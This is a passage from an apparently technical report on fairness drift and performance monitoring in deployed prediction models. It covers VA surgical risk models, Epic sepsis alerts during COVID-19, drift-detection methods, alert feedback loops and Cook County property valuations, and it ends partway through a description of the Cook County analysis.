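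The maximum mean discrepancy detector raised almost no false alarms, but with its default settings it missed every simulated shift in age, including the 20-year one. An organisation that chooses a detector for its low false alarm rate could easily pick that one. Injecting a known change into past data, as Singh did, is an easy way to find out before release whether a monitor that rarely raises alarms can detect anything.

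## Surgical risk models at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 2013 to 2023

In a 2025 study of fairness drift, Davis and colleagues tested three surgical risk models every quarter for ten years, each time on new patients from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals.

Davis and colleagues based their models on the American College of Surgeons' universal risk calculator, a tool in clinical use that estimates a patient's chance of common complications before an operation. The College has updated its calculator repeatedly, but it has not used fairness to decide when to update or to judge the new version. Davis and colleagues fitted their own models to VA records, using similar inputs, and applied them to later records; they did not test the calculator itself. No surgeon saw the models' predictions, so the predictions could not change anyone's care or distort the recorded outcomes.

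Davis and colleagues developed three models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Each model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs were facts known before surgery, such as chronic illnesses and the type of operation, and did not include race. The researchers used the 172,345 operations from 2013 for development: 70 per cent to fit the models, 10 per cent to tune them and 20 per cent to measure a baseline. The other 1,567,321 operations in the cohort took place between January 2014 and September 2023.

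Readmissions fell from 9.3 per cent of operations in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2023, and the share of operations on women rose from 7.6 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths stayed near 1 per cent and pneumonia near 2 per cent. Davis and colleagues ran two versions of each model over these years. They left the first unchanged and updated the second whenever a monitor detected that its calibration had worsened.

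### How the updating procedure worked

Earlier work at the VA had suggested that calibration was the main property to monitor. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) compared seven kinds of model that predicted kidney injury and death among hospital patients. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk, but the risks they predicted drifted from the observed frequencies. The models over-predicted more as the events became rarer.

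The updating procedure has three parts. The first is a dynamic calibration curve, which estimates how often the outcome now occurs at each level of predicted risk. In its basic form the curve is

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If the predictions are correct, a is 0 and b is 1. An ordinary calibration curve is fitted once to a fixed set of patients, but this one moves a little with new outcomes. Let y be 1 if a patient had the outcome and 0 if not, and let q be the curve's current estimate for that patient. The update is

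a ← a + η(y − q) and b ← b + η(y − q) × log-odds of the prediction,

where η is a small step size that a standard algorithm called Adam adjusts along the way. Each patient's influence fades as later ones arrive, so the curve describes recent performance.

The second part is a drift detector called adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It monitors each patient's calibration error, which is 3 percentage points if the model predicts a 10 per cent risk and the curve puts the true risk at 7 per cent. The detector keeps a window of recent errors, splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points, and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it discards the older part. The permitted difference is larger when either part contains few patients. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version, which raises an alarm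 only when errors have increased. The update then uses the patients left in the window, because they reflect the model's current performance. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team developed the system, reported that it was highly accurate in tests on simulated data.

The third part is a statistical test that chooses among four responses:

- Keep the current model.
- Correct the intercept, which shifts every prediction's log-odds by the same amount.
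- Recalibrate linearly, which also stretches or compresses the log-odds.
- Recalibrate flexibly, with a curve that can make different corrections at low and high risks.

A flexible correction fitted to few patients may overfit by matching chance patterns in their data. In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) designed the test to limit this overfitting and to account for the size of the updating sample. Davis explains in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* that the aim is to recommend a simple update unless a more complex one would perform better.

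All three corrections use only the model's score, so two patients with the same score before the update have the same score after it, whatever their race or sex. If a score of 5 per cent means a true risk of 4 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women, no such correction can make it accurate for both.

| Model | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
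| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

The models for death, pneumonia and readmission all needed recalibration in the first year after their training data ended. Without updates, accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three, most of all for readmission. Updating stabilised calibration for death and pneumonia but did not restore accuracy. For readmission it restored both, though sensitivity fell below its starting level. This is probably because the old model had come to over-predict as readmissions became rarer. Lowering the scores while keeping the same threshold flags fewer patients, which reduces false alarms but misses more readmissions.

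### The gaps in the 2013 baseline

Davis and colleagues classified patients using the thresholds that gave the best average of sensitivity and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) in the whole population. These were predicted risks of 3.8 per cent for death, 8.8 per cent for readmission and 3.7 per cent for pneumonia. They measured calibration error as the average distance between predicted and observed risk, using the integrated calibration index. For each measure, they subtracted the value for White patients from the value for Black patients, and the value for men from the value for women. The table gives these differences in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

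| Measure | Comparison | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Black minus White | +2.0* | −0.5 | +1.3* |
| Sensitivity | Black minus White | +5.4 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| False positive rate | Black minus White | −2.0* | +0.8 | −1.2* |
| Calibration error | Black minus White | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Accuracy | Women minus men | +12.5* | +9.6* | +9.0* |
| Sensitivity | Women minus men | +8.6 | −13.8* | −17.9* |
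| False positive rate | Women minus men | −12.5* | −11.4* | −9.3* |
| Calibration error | Women minus men | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The accuracy figures are easy to misread. Only 1 per cent of patients died, so a model that never flagged anyone would have been 99 per cent accurate, compared with 78 per cent for the death model. When an outcome is this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

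The models appear to be more accurate for women and more sensitive for men. Using the same threshold for both sexes can produce both differences if women, who had complications less often, also had lower scores. Which sex the pneumonia model treated worse therefore depends on whether false alarms or missed cases matter more.

### Changes by race

The readmission model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, and the gap between the two groups stayed stable. Updating the model left that gap about the same size.

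The pneumonia model drifted differently, losing accuracy in both groups but faster for Black patients. The gap between the groups widened over the decade (p < 0.01 for the trend). Accuracy in the 2013 test set was 1.3 points higher for Black patients, so a faster decline would at first have closed the gap. The widening suggests that accuracy for Black patients then fell below that of the other group. A growing share of Black patients who never developed pneumonia would have received a high-risk label. Updating the model improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap.

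Davis and colleagues built the readmission and pneumonia models in the same way from the same hospitals' records, but the 2013 baseline was a good guide to the later racial gap in accuracy for readmission and a poor one for pneumonia. Monitoring calibration alone would have missed the change for pneumonia. The calibration gaps between Black and White patients showed no significant trend for any outcome, with or without updating, although those for pneumonia and readmission rose in 2023.

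### Changes by sex

The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models (p < 0.01). Updating brought the gap back near its starting size for readmission. For death, updating slowed the widening but did not fully reverse it. For pneumonia, the trend with updating did not differ significantly from the trend without it (p = 0.73 to 0.75). Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating eased some of the drift in the pneumonia model, but their test does not support this claim.

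In the original pneumonia model, by contrast, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed, which made the model fairer by this measure. The gap narrowed because calibration deteriorated for men while staying stable for women.

A single change could explain both trends. Suppose the model increasingly over-predicted men's risk. Men started with the lower calibration error, so an increase would bring them closer to women. They also started with the lower accuracy, so extra false alarms would take them further away. Here are invented numbers that begin with the real gaps of 0.4 and 9 points:

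| | Men, 2013 | Women, 2013 | Gap | Men, later | Women, later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (points) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy (%) | 80 | 89 | 9 | 75 | 87 | 12 |

The patient records are consistent with over-prediction of pneumonia. Renal failure rose from 11.5 per cent of cases in 2013 to 14.6 per cent in the following years, and heart failure rose from 9.9 to 12.3 per cent, while the pneumonia rate did not change. A model that adds risk for each recorded illness would have predicted more pneumonia than occurred. Davis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

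Updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women. The updated model's calibration gap between men and women stayed stable over the decade, but in the later years it was larger than the gap in the model without updates. An organisation that judged the two versions by this gap alone would have kept the model without updates, whose predictions were worse for men and no better for women.

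### Why one update for everyone mostly serves the largest group

Men had 1,580,989 of the operations (91 per cent) and women had 158,677. Davis and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains why updating helped men more. A correction fitted to all patients minimises the average error, and men's operations count for about ten times as much as women's in that average.

Suppose a model's predictions are 1 percentage point too high for men and exactly right for women. If 91% of the population are men, the predictions are 0.91 points too high on average. If an analyst subtracts 0.91 points from every prediction, those for men are only 0.09 points too high, but those for women are now 0.91 points too low. The average size of the error falls from 0.91 to 0.16 points, so the update looks like a success. Real recalibration adjusts log-odds, but it also weights each group by its size.

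The detector also averages over all patients, so it is much less likely to flag a rise in calibration error among women than the same rise among men.

In the VA data, updating restored or improved accuracy for both sexes. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, however, applying the same recalibration to everyone improved calibration overall but enlarged the differences between groups, which were greatest by sex and residential instability. Analysts still have practical reasons to prefer a single correction. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* fitted one recalibration to the whole population for consistency and simplicity, although falls were more common among women (2.4 per cent) than men (1.7 per cent).

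### Limits of the study

Even this cohort becomes small when divided by group and quarter. Women had about 3,700 operations and fewer than 40 deaths a quarter, so quarterly estimates of the models' sensitivity for women are very uncertain. Davis and colleagues could not study racial groups other than Black and White patients because the numbers were too small.

The researchers describe the work as exploratory. They did not correct for the number of tests but used a significance level of 1 per cent instead of 5. Nine measures, three outcomes, two comparisons and two versions of each model allow 108 tests for a trend in a gap. About one would be expected to pass by chance, and at least twelve did. Several of these are not separate findings, because accuracy and the false positive rate are almost the same measure here, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The researchers also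 tested for straight-line trends, which can miss a gap that opens for two years and closes again.

The study measured predictions, not their effects on care, so it cannot show whether the drift would have harmed any patient. That would depend on how surgeons used the risk estimates.

### Updates that take subgroups into account

One remedy is to change the model only for the people it now serves badly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that searches for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen sharply. In a test on health insurance prediction, the researchers fitted a new model to 2,000 recent records and used it only for the subgroup SHIFT had found, keeping the original for everyone else. This worked about as well for that subgroup as replacing the model for everyone, and it avoided the drop in performance that full replacement caused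 in another subgroup. This is only one example, and the method needs enough recent data to find the affected people.

The choice of training data also matters. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared four policies for a model that predicts the weeks in which young people with type 1 diabetes will have repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They used records from 496 participants, divided into six consecutive batches. The table shows the average gap in sensitivity, in percentage points.

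| Policy | Sex | Age | Carer's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Retrain on the latest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Retrain on a random sample of all past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Retrain on all past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

In every column, retraining on all past data, or on a random sample of it, gave smaller gaps than never retraining. These retrained models also ranked patients by risk more accurately. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch consistently amplified disparities, but in their own averages that policy had the smallest gap for sex.

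Predictions changed between one version and the next for 5.4 per cent of participants from lower-income households and 3.6 per cent of those from higher-income ones. With so few participants, that difference amounts to a handful of children, but the measure is useful because many individual predictions can change while a group's average stays the same.

Adding data does not reliably help a group for which a model performs poorly. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) combined intensive care records from different sources and found that adding records sometimes improved fairness and sometimes worsened it. Extra records increase the sample size, but they can also introduce a distribution shift. Many intuitive ways of choosing which records to add were unreliable, and the paper recommends combining added data with recalibration.

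*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied updates that added a test result to clinical models at two hospitals. The updated models caught more patients overall, but patients without the test result fell below those who had one on the alert lists. Because doctors order tests unevenly across groups, such an update can create a fairness gap even if no group's measurements have changed. The study suggests reporting alert rates separately for patients without the new data, overall and by group.

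Anyone who updates a model also needs to check whether the update narrowed a gap. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examined audits that run the old and new models on the same fresh cases, as Davis and colleagues did, and average

size of the new model's gap − size of the old model's gap

over several periods. Chance differences make a gap of zero look larger than zero, because the size of a gap cannot be negative. Suppose the old model has no gap in sensitivity and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 true cases per period in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model will show a gap of about 2 points on average. The audit will therefore report an increase of about 3 points when the real increase is 5. Auditing more periods makes the result more precise without removing the error. Keeping the sign of each gap, so that positive and negative errors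 can cancel, avoids the problem.

Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits with 1,250 people per period. A common method of calculating intervals gave 78 correct conclusions, 3 wrong ones and 1,919 inconclusive results. Another common method, applied to the same data with intervals of the same width, gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones. Thirteen of those 43 wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced the gap by more than half a point.

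Even a real reduction in the gap between groups can leave one of them worse off. In Ceross and Zhu's comparison using US Census employment data from 29 states, regular updating reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points on average, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When the researchers weighted the same predictions by the number of people each record represents, the gap grew by 0.5 points instead.

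## Hospital alert models during the COVID-19 pandemic

The surgical models in the previous section drifted over a decade, and no surgeon saw their predictions. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed who was in hospital, while nurses and doctors were acting on alerts from models already in use. One of these was the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

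### The sepsis alert in spring 2020

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues discussed the case in a 2021 letter on dataset shift in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, to find out whether other hospitals had the same problem (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). They used the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

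| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

In the six weeks between the first two columns, the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent although there were 35 per cent fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many low-risk patients were missing. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14 per cent. The other 7 points came from additional alerts.

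Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot show how many of the new alerts were wrong. Some were probably correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts and found that 28 per cent of patients who tested positive for the coronavirus met the criteria for sepsis. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and because alerts took up staff time when staff had little available.

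### How the model and its evaluations have changed

The original model had problems before the pandemic. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found a value of 0.65. One suspected reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already begun treating an infection.

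Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built from decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set each threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

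| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, lowest to highest site | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Epic's own figures for version 2 were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they were a fair guide to performance in use. They were less helpful for choosing a threshold, because the score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

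How well version 2 appears to perform also depends on whether an analyst evaluates it by patient or by prediction, because the model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated it both ways on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, while staff could not see the scores.

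| Unit of evaluation | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

For patients who developed sepsis, the first method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays were often only a few hours long, which left little time for a false alert. The second method checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The 0.62 may be unusually low because these hospitals had not tuned the model. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level values of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon at the four health systems that had tuned it.

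Tuttle and colleagues also found a large gap by age. With one threshold for everyone, the model flagged 67 per cent of sepsis cases among patients over 69, but only 35 per cent among those under 34. Its false positive rate was 32 per cent in the older group and less than 1 per cent in the younger. The youngest group had only 54 cases, but the gap in sensitivity is much larger than sampling error would explain. Results for men and women were similar.

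### Detecting a shift before outcomes are known

In March 2020 a hospital could not wait months to compare an alert model's predictions with outcomes. Several monitoring methods use only the model's inputs and scores, but each works only under certain assumptions.

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent records with a batch from development. The maximum mean discrepancy, a detector that Singh tested, measures how alike records are within each batch and subtracts how alike they are across batches. The analyst then shuffles the records between the two batches many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. If this rarely happens, the inputs have probably changed. For X-rays, another model first compresses each image into a few hundred numbers. A classifier-based test fits a second model to tell new records from old ones. If that model does no better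 than guessing, the batches look alike. This test can reveal new combinations of inputs that look normal individually, though it may not show which inputs changed. Both tests detect changes in P(X), so using them to protect patients assumes that harmful changes alter the inputs and that harmless ones mostly do not.

Another approach tests the model's outputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) showed how to estimate a new base rate from predictions alone. For a model that flags or does not flag,

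flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate),

which gives

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In group B of the clinic example, sensitivity was 80 per cent and the false positive rate was 20 per cent. If the flag rate rises from 32 to 44 per cent, the new base rate is (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 40 per cent. With more than two categories, the analyst inverts the whole confusion matrix. The calculation fails if the model flags ill and healthy people equally often, because the denominator is then zero.

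The formula also assumes label shift, in which ill people look the same as they did in development, but COVID-19 was a new disease. If feverish patients without sepsis began to set off alerts, the formula would count them as extra sepsis cases.

Confidence-based estimation uses a model's scores to estimate its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, the average score of flagged patients estimates the positive predictive value. If that average falls from 0.3 to 0.2 in a month, the estimate falls from 30 to 20 per cent. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, note that this method needs a large sample as well as good calibration. The calibration must also hold for the new patients, which nobody can check without their outcomes.

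Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, measure disagreement between versions of a model. They train the model so that they can draw many slightly different versions of it. They then take repeated samples of patients from the development data. For each sample, they find the version that disagrees most often with the model's usual predictions and record the share of patients on which it disagrees. After release, they calculate the same figure for new patients and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the recorded values. They expect the versions to disagree more on the kinds of patient the model gets wrong, but if every version makes the same mistake, there is no alarm. In tests that included predicting deaths on hospital wards, they reported few false alarms from harmless shifts in the data.

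A hospital may not need these assumptions when an early outcome is available. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days, as an early warning.

### What these methods found in hospital data

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their model was used to detect 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart. They compared samples of 500 images from different months, using a two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs together. The test detected the first wave of COVID-19 and its end, with a delay, although the model's average AUROC barely changed.

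The shift was real but did little measurable harm, and a hospital that switched off its model in response to the alarm would have lost a tool that still worked. The stable AUROC is only partly reassuring, because it covers the 14 findings the model was built to detect and does not measure whether the model helped doctors recognise the new disease. The researchers also used an automatic text tool to extract the true findings from radiologists' reports, and that tool could become less accurate when the reports change.

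They then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images from one kind of patient. Replacing 5 per cent with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test, but it took 30 per cent for patients over 65. Part of this difference arises because older patients already made up 62 per cent of the population, so the larger replacement raised their share by only about 11 points, compared with about 5 for the young. Even so, the test needed roughly twice as large a change among older patients. It detected an increase in male patients only when 40 per cent of the sample was replaced. With samples of 500 images it never detected that increase, and a small hospital may take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

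A shift alarm can be useful even when measured performance is stable. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, the same ratio as among its patients. If the model is wrong for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, its error rate is 9 per cent. If women come to make up 90 per cent of patients, a monthly check that still uses 90 men and 10 women will still give 9 per cent, but the real error rate will be about 19 per cent.

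Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared the pandemic period with earlier years by running two-sample tests on the outputs of a model fitted to the earlier data. They found no significant shift when they tested the pandemic period as a whole, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first lockdown, that averaging over months had hidden.

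Smaller changes sometimes mattered too. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive version of a heart-damage test. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's performance fell for some patients. AUROC dropped by 0.12 for people with respiratory disease, and by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system after one of the two changes.

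When the monitor detected a shift, Subasri and colleagues updated the model on the latest 60 days of data. They report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. The size of that gain is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. Repairs could also help one kind of hospital and harm another, since adding more data from community hospitals steadily worsened the model's performance at academic ones.

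Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model's performance on new data can be predicted before release or without labels for that data. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital without any diagnoses from that hospital. In the best case, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, meaning only one adjacent pair of models was in the wrong order. The ranking helps a hospital choose a model, but it does not show whether the best model is good enough.

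*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated changes of scanner or patient sex in chest X-rays and compared the resulting changes in performance with those on real images. The correlation between the two was 0.93, against 0.30 for the best conventional method. The rank correlation was only 0.49, so the simulation probably distinguished large changes in performance from small ones better than it ordered similar ones. The effects of changes in patients were harder to predict than the effects of changes of scanner. Measurements made in development can therefore predict performance in use when developers know which change to simulate, but developers in 2019 could not have known to simulate COVID-19.

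### Harm that monitors of inputs and explanations can miss

Monitoring can also make the opposite error and find no shift while a model is doing harm. The clearest case is concept shift, in which the outcome changes for patients whose recorded inputs look the same. Shappell and colleagues found that deaths among patients with COVID-19 sepsis fell from 33 to 15 per cent between early 2020 and late 2022, while deaths from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed stable. A model fitted to the first patients could predict more than twice as many deaths as later occurred. If its inputs did not include vaccination or new treatments, a test on those inputs might show little change. Confidence-based estimation would also fail, because it assumes that the outdated scores are still accurate.

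Zafar and colleagues looked for hidden harm to one group by fitting a model to COMPAS, a public dataset of US defendants often used in fairness research, and then adding random noise to the recorded ages and races.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, protected group | 37.8% | 70.4% |
| False positive rate, privileged group | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy, protected group | 63.9% | 59.8% |
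| Accuracy, privileged group | 68.0% | 63.6% |

The gap in false positive rates grew from 28 to 34 percentage points, but the model's explanations stayed largely the same. The explanations came from TreeSHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the shift. An auditor who checked only the explanations would have seen no cause for concern. A test on age alone also missed a milder version of the shift, even though that version raised the protected group's false positive rate to 44.5 per cent.

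A simpler monitor that tracked flag rates could have detected the larger change without outcome data. False positive rates rose by about 30 points while accuracy fell by only 4, which is possible only if the model also flagged many more of the people who did reoffend. If half of the protected group reoffended, the group's flag rate must have risen by about 28 points. The noise was artificial, so the experiment shows that explanations can stay stable while errors increase, but not that this is common.

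Zafar and colleagues' proposed remedy is to combine several monitors and call for an audit if any of them raises an alarm. This combination called for an audit in all 22 of their tests, including one on household spending data where the AUROC had only gone from 87.00 to 86.99 per cent. They acknowledge the risk of false alarms but did not report how often the system raises no alarm when nothing has changed.

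### When a useful alert looks wrong

Outcome data also have limits, because an alert can change the outcome. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts. If treatment prevents the event a model predicted, a correct alert will look false in the later records.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used simulations to estimate the size of this bias. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving an effective treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured positive predictive value was about 65 per cent too low in relative terms and measured sensitivity about 40 per cent too low, although the model had not changed. More effective alerts had lower measured performance. A hospital that trusted these figures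 might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

Alerts can also bias an evaluation in the model's favor. Researchers commonly count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the measured accuracy of version 2. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 arrived, which suggests the effect was not large, but the hospitals were already using alerts from version 1, which may have raised the rate earlier.

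In a more dangerous case, a prediction makes itself come true. Suppose a model wrongly gives certain patients no chance of surviving intensive care, so doctors stop offering it to them. The patients then die, which makes the model appear accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues that a rise or fall in measured performance after release does not prove benefit or harm. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is not useful for treatment decisions, because if acting on its predictions had prevented deaths, fewer patients would have died than it predicted.

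The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from a random sample of patients and measure performance on them. This gives an unbiased estimate but denies those patients a warning that may help them. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

Hospitals can instead track the outcome they care about, such as deaths from sepsis. But deaths also change with the seasons and with other improvements in care. If deaths do not fall, staff may be ignoring an accurate model.

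Analysts could also add treatment to the model as an input, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make matters worse. Doctors treat sicker patients more often, so an ordinary model may associate treatment with higher risk and then predict even more events among the people whom treatment has protected. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Ideally, these models use data from randomised trials. Otherwise, they need records detailed enough to adjust for every important difference between treated and untreated patients.

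Ansari and colleagues keep the original model and correct its measured performance:

true PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the model on the event rate) / (share of patients flagged).

In the earlier readmission example, nurses telephoned 100 flagged patients and prevented 30 of the 50 readmissions that would have occurred. If the hospital had 1,000 patients in all, the model flagged 10 per cent of them, and the calls lowered the overall readmission rate by 3 percentage points. The observed rate among flagged patients was 0.20, so the corrected value is 0.20 + 0.03 / 0.10, or 50 per cent, which matches the share who would have returned without the calls.

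The 3 points are hard to estimate. The hospital must estimate how much a telephone call reduces the risk of return, and how many more calls nurses make because of the model. An unrecorded difference between patients who get calls and those who do not would distort the result. So far the evidence for the method comes from simulations and covers only models that make one prediction per patient, which excludes the sepsis model because it produces a new score every 15 minutes.

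Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that a hospital must also decide what should trigger an alarm once it has corrected for treatment. It could require a minimum positive predictive value overall, require a separate minimum for each protected group, or check that predictions are not too extreme for any kind of patient. The last rule is the strictest and can detect a problem soonest, but its alarms may come from a very small group of patients or from a flaw the model had before its release.

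## Property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois

Cook County, which includes Chicago, reassesses a third of its territory each year. A home's assessed value therefore normally stays fixed for three years while its market price changes, unlike the scores of the sepsis model in the previous section, which update constantly. Owners pay property tax in proportion to the assessed value. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied how the fairness of these values changed between reassessments, and what happened when the county introduced one model in three different housing markets.

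Until 2018 the county fitted a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted values by hand without documenting how. Fritz Kaegi became assessor that December, and his office replaced this system with a gradient-boosted model. Such a model adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It now covers the whole county and uses more detailed location data, such as flood risk and airport noise. The office also published its code and data, according to a speaker in Posit's *Open Source Property Assessment* (2023). The county used the new model in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023.

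### What the price slope measures

The basic quantity is the assessment-to-price ratio, which is the county's estimate of a home's market value divided by its sale price. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was correct. If every home had a ratio of 0.8, all the estimates would be too low, but each owner would still pay a fair share of the total tax. The tax becomes unfair when ratios differ between homes.

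Liu measures this with the price slope, b, in

log(ratio) = a + b × log(sale price).

A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio on average. A negative slope means that cheaper homes tend to have higher ratios, a pattern assessors call regressivity. Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43, so a home that sold for half the price of another had a ratio about 1.35 times as high (2 to the power 0.43). If the county valued a $400,000 home correctly, it would value a $200,000 home at about $269,000. At a tax rate of 1.69 per cent, Chicago's estimated effective rate in 2022, the cheaper home's owner would pay about $4,550 a year instead of $3,380.

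When the ratio of a home's valuation to its sale price falls as price rises, part of that negative slope is an artefact. A buyer who pays an unusually high price for a home lowers its ratio, so ratios tend to fall with price even when valuations are right on average. *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the assessor's office, shows that even the most accurate possible predictor produces this pattern when the available data cannot fully explain prices. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

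### The results in the three regions

To estimate the effect of the new model in Chicago, Liu used a difference-in-differences design on 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022:

1. Compare homes sold in the same township and the same quarter, so that a general rise in local prices or assessments cancels out.
2. Measure how much Chicago's price slope changed after the county introduced the new values at the start of 2021.
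3. Measure how much the slope changed over the same quarters in the suburbs, which still had their old values.
4. Subtract the suburban change from Chicago's.

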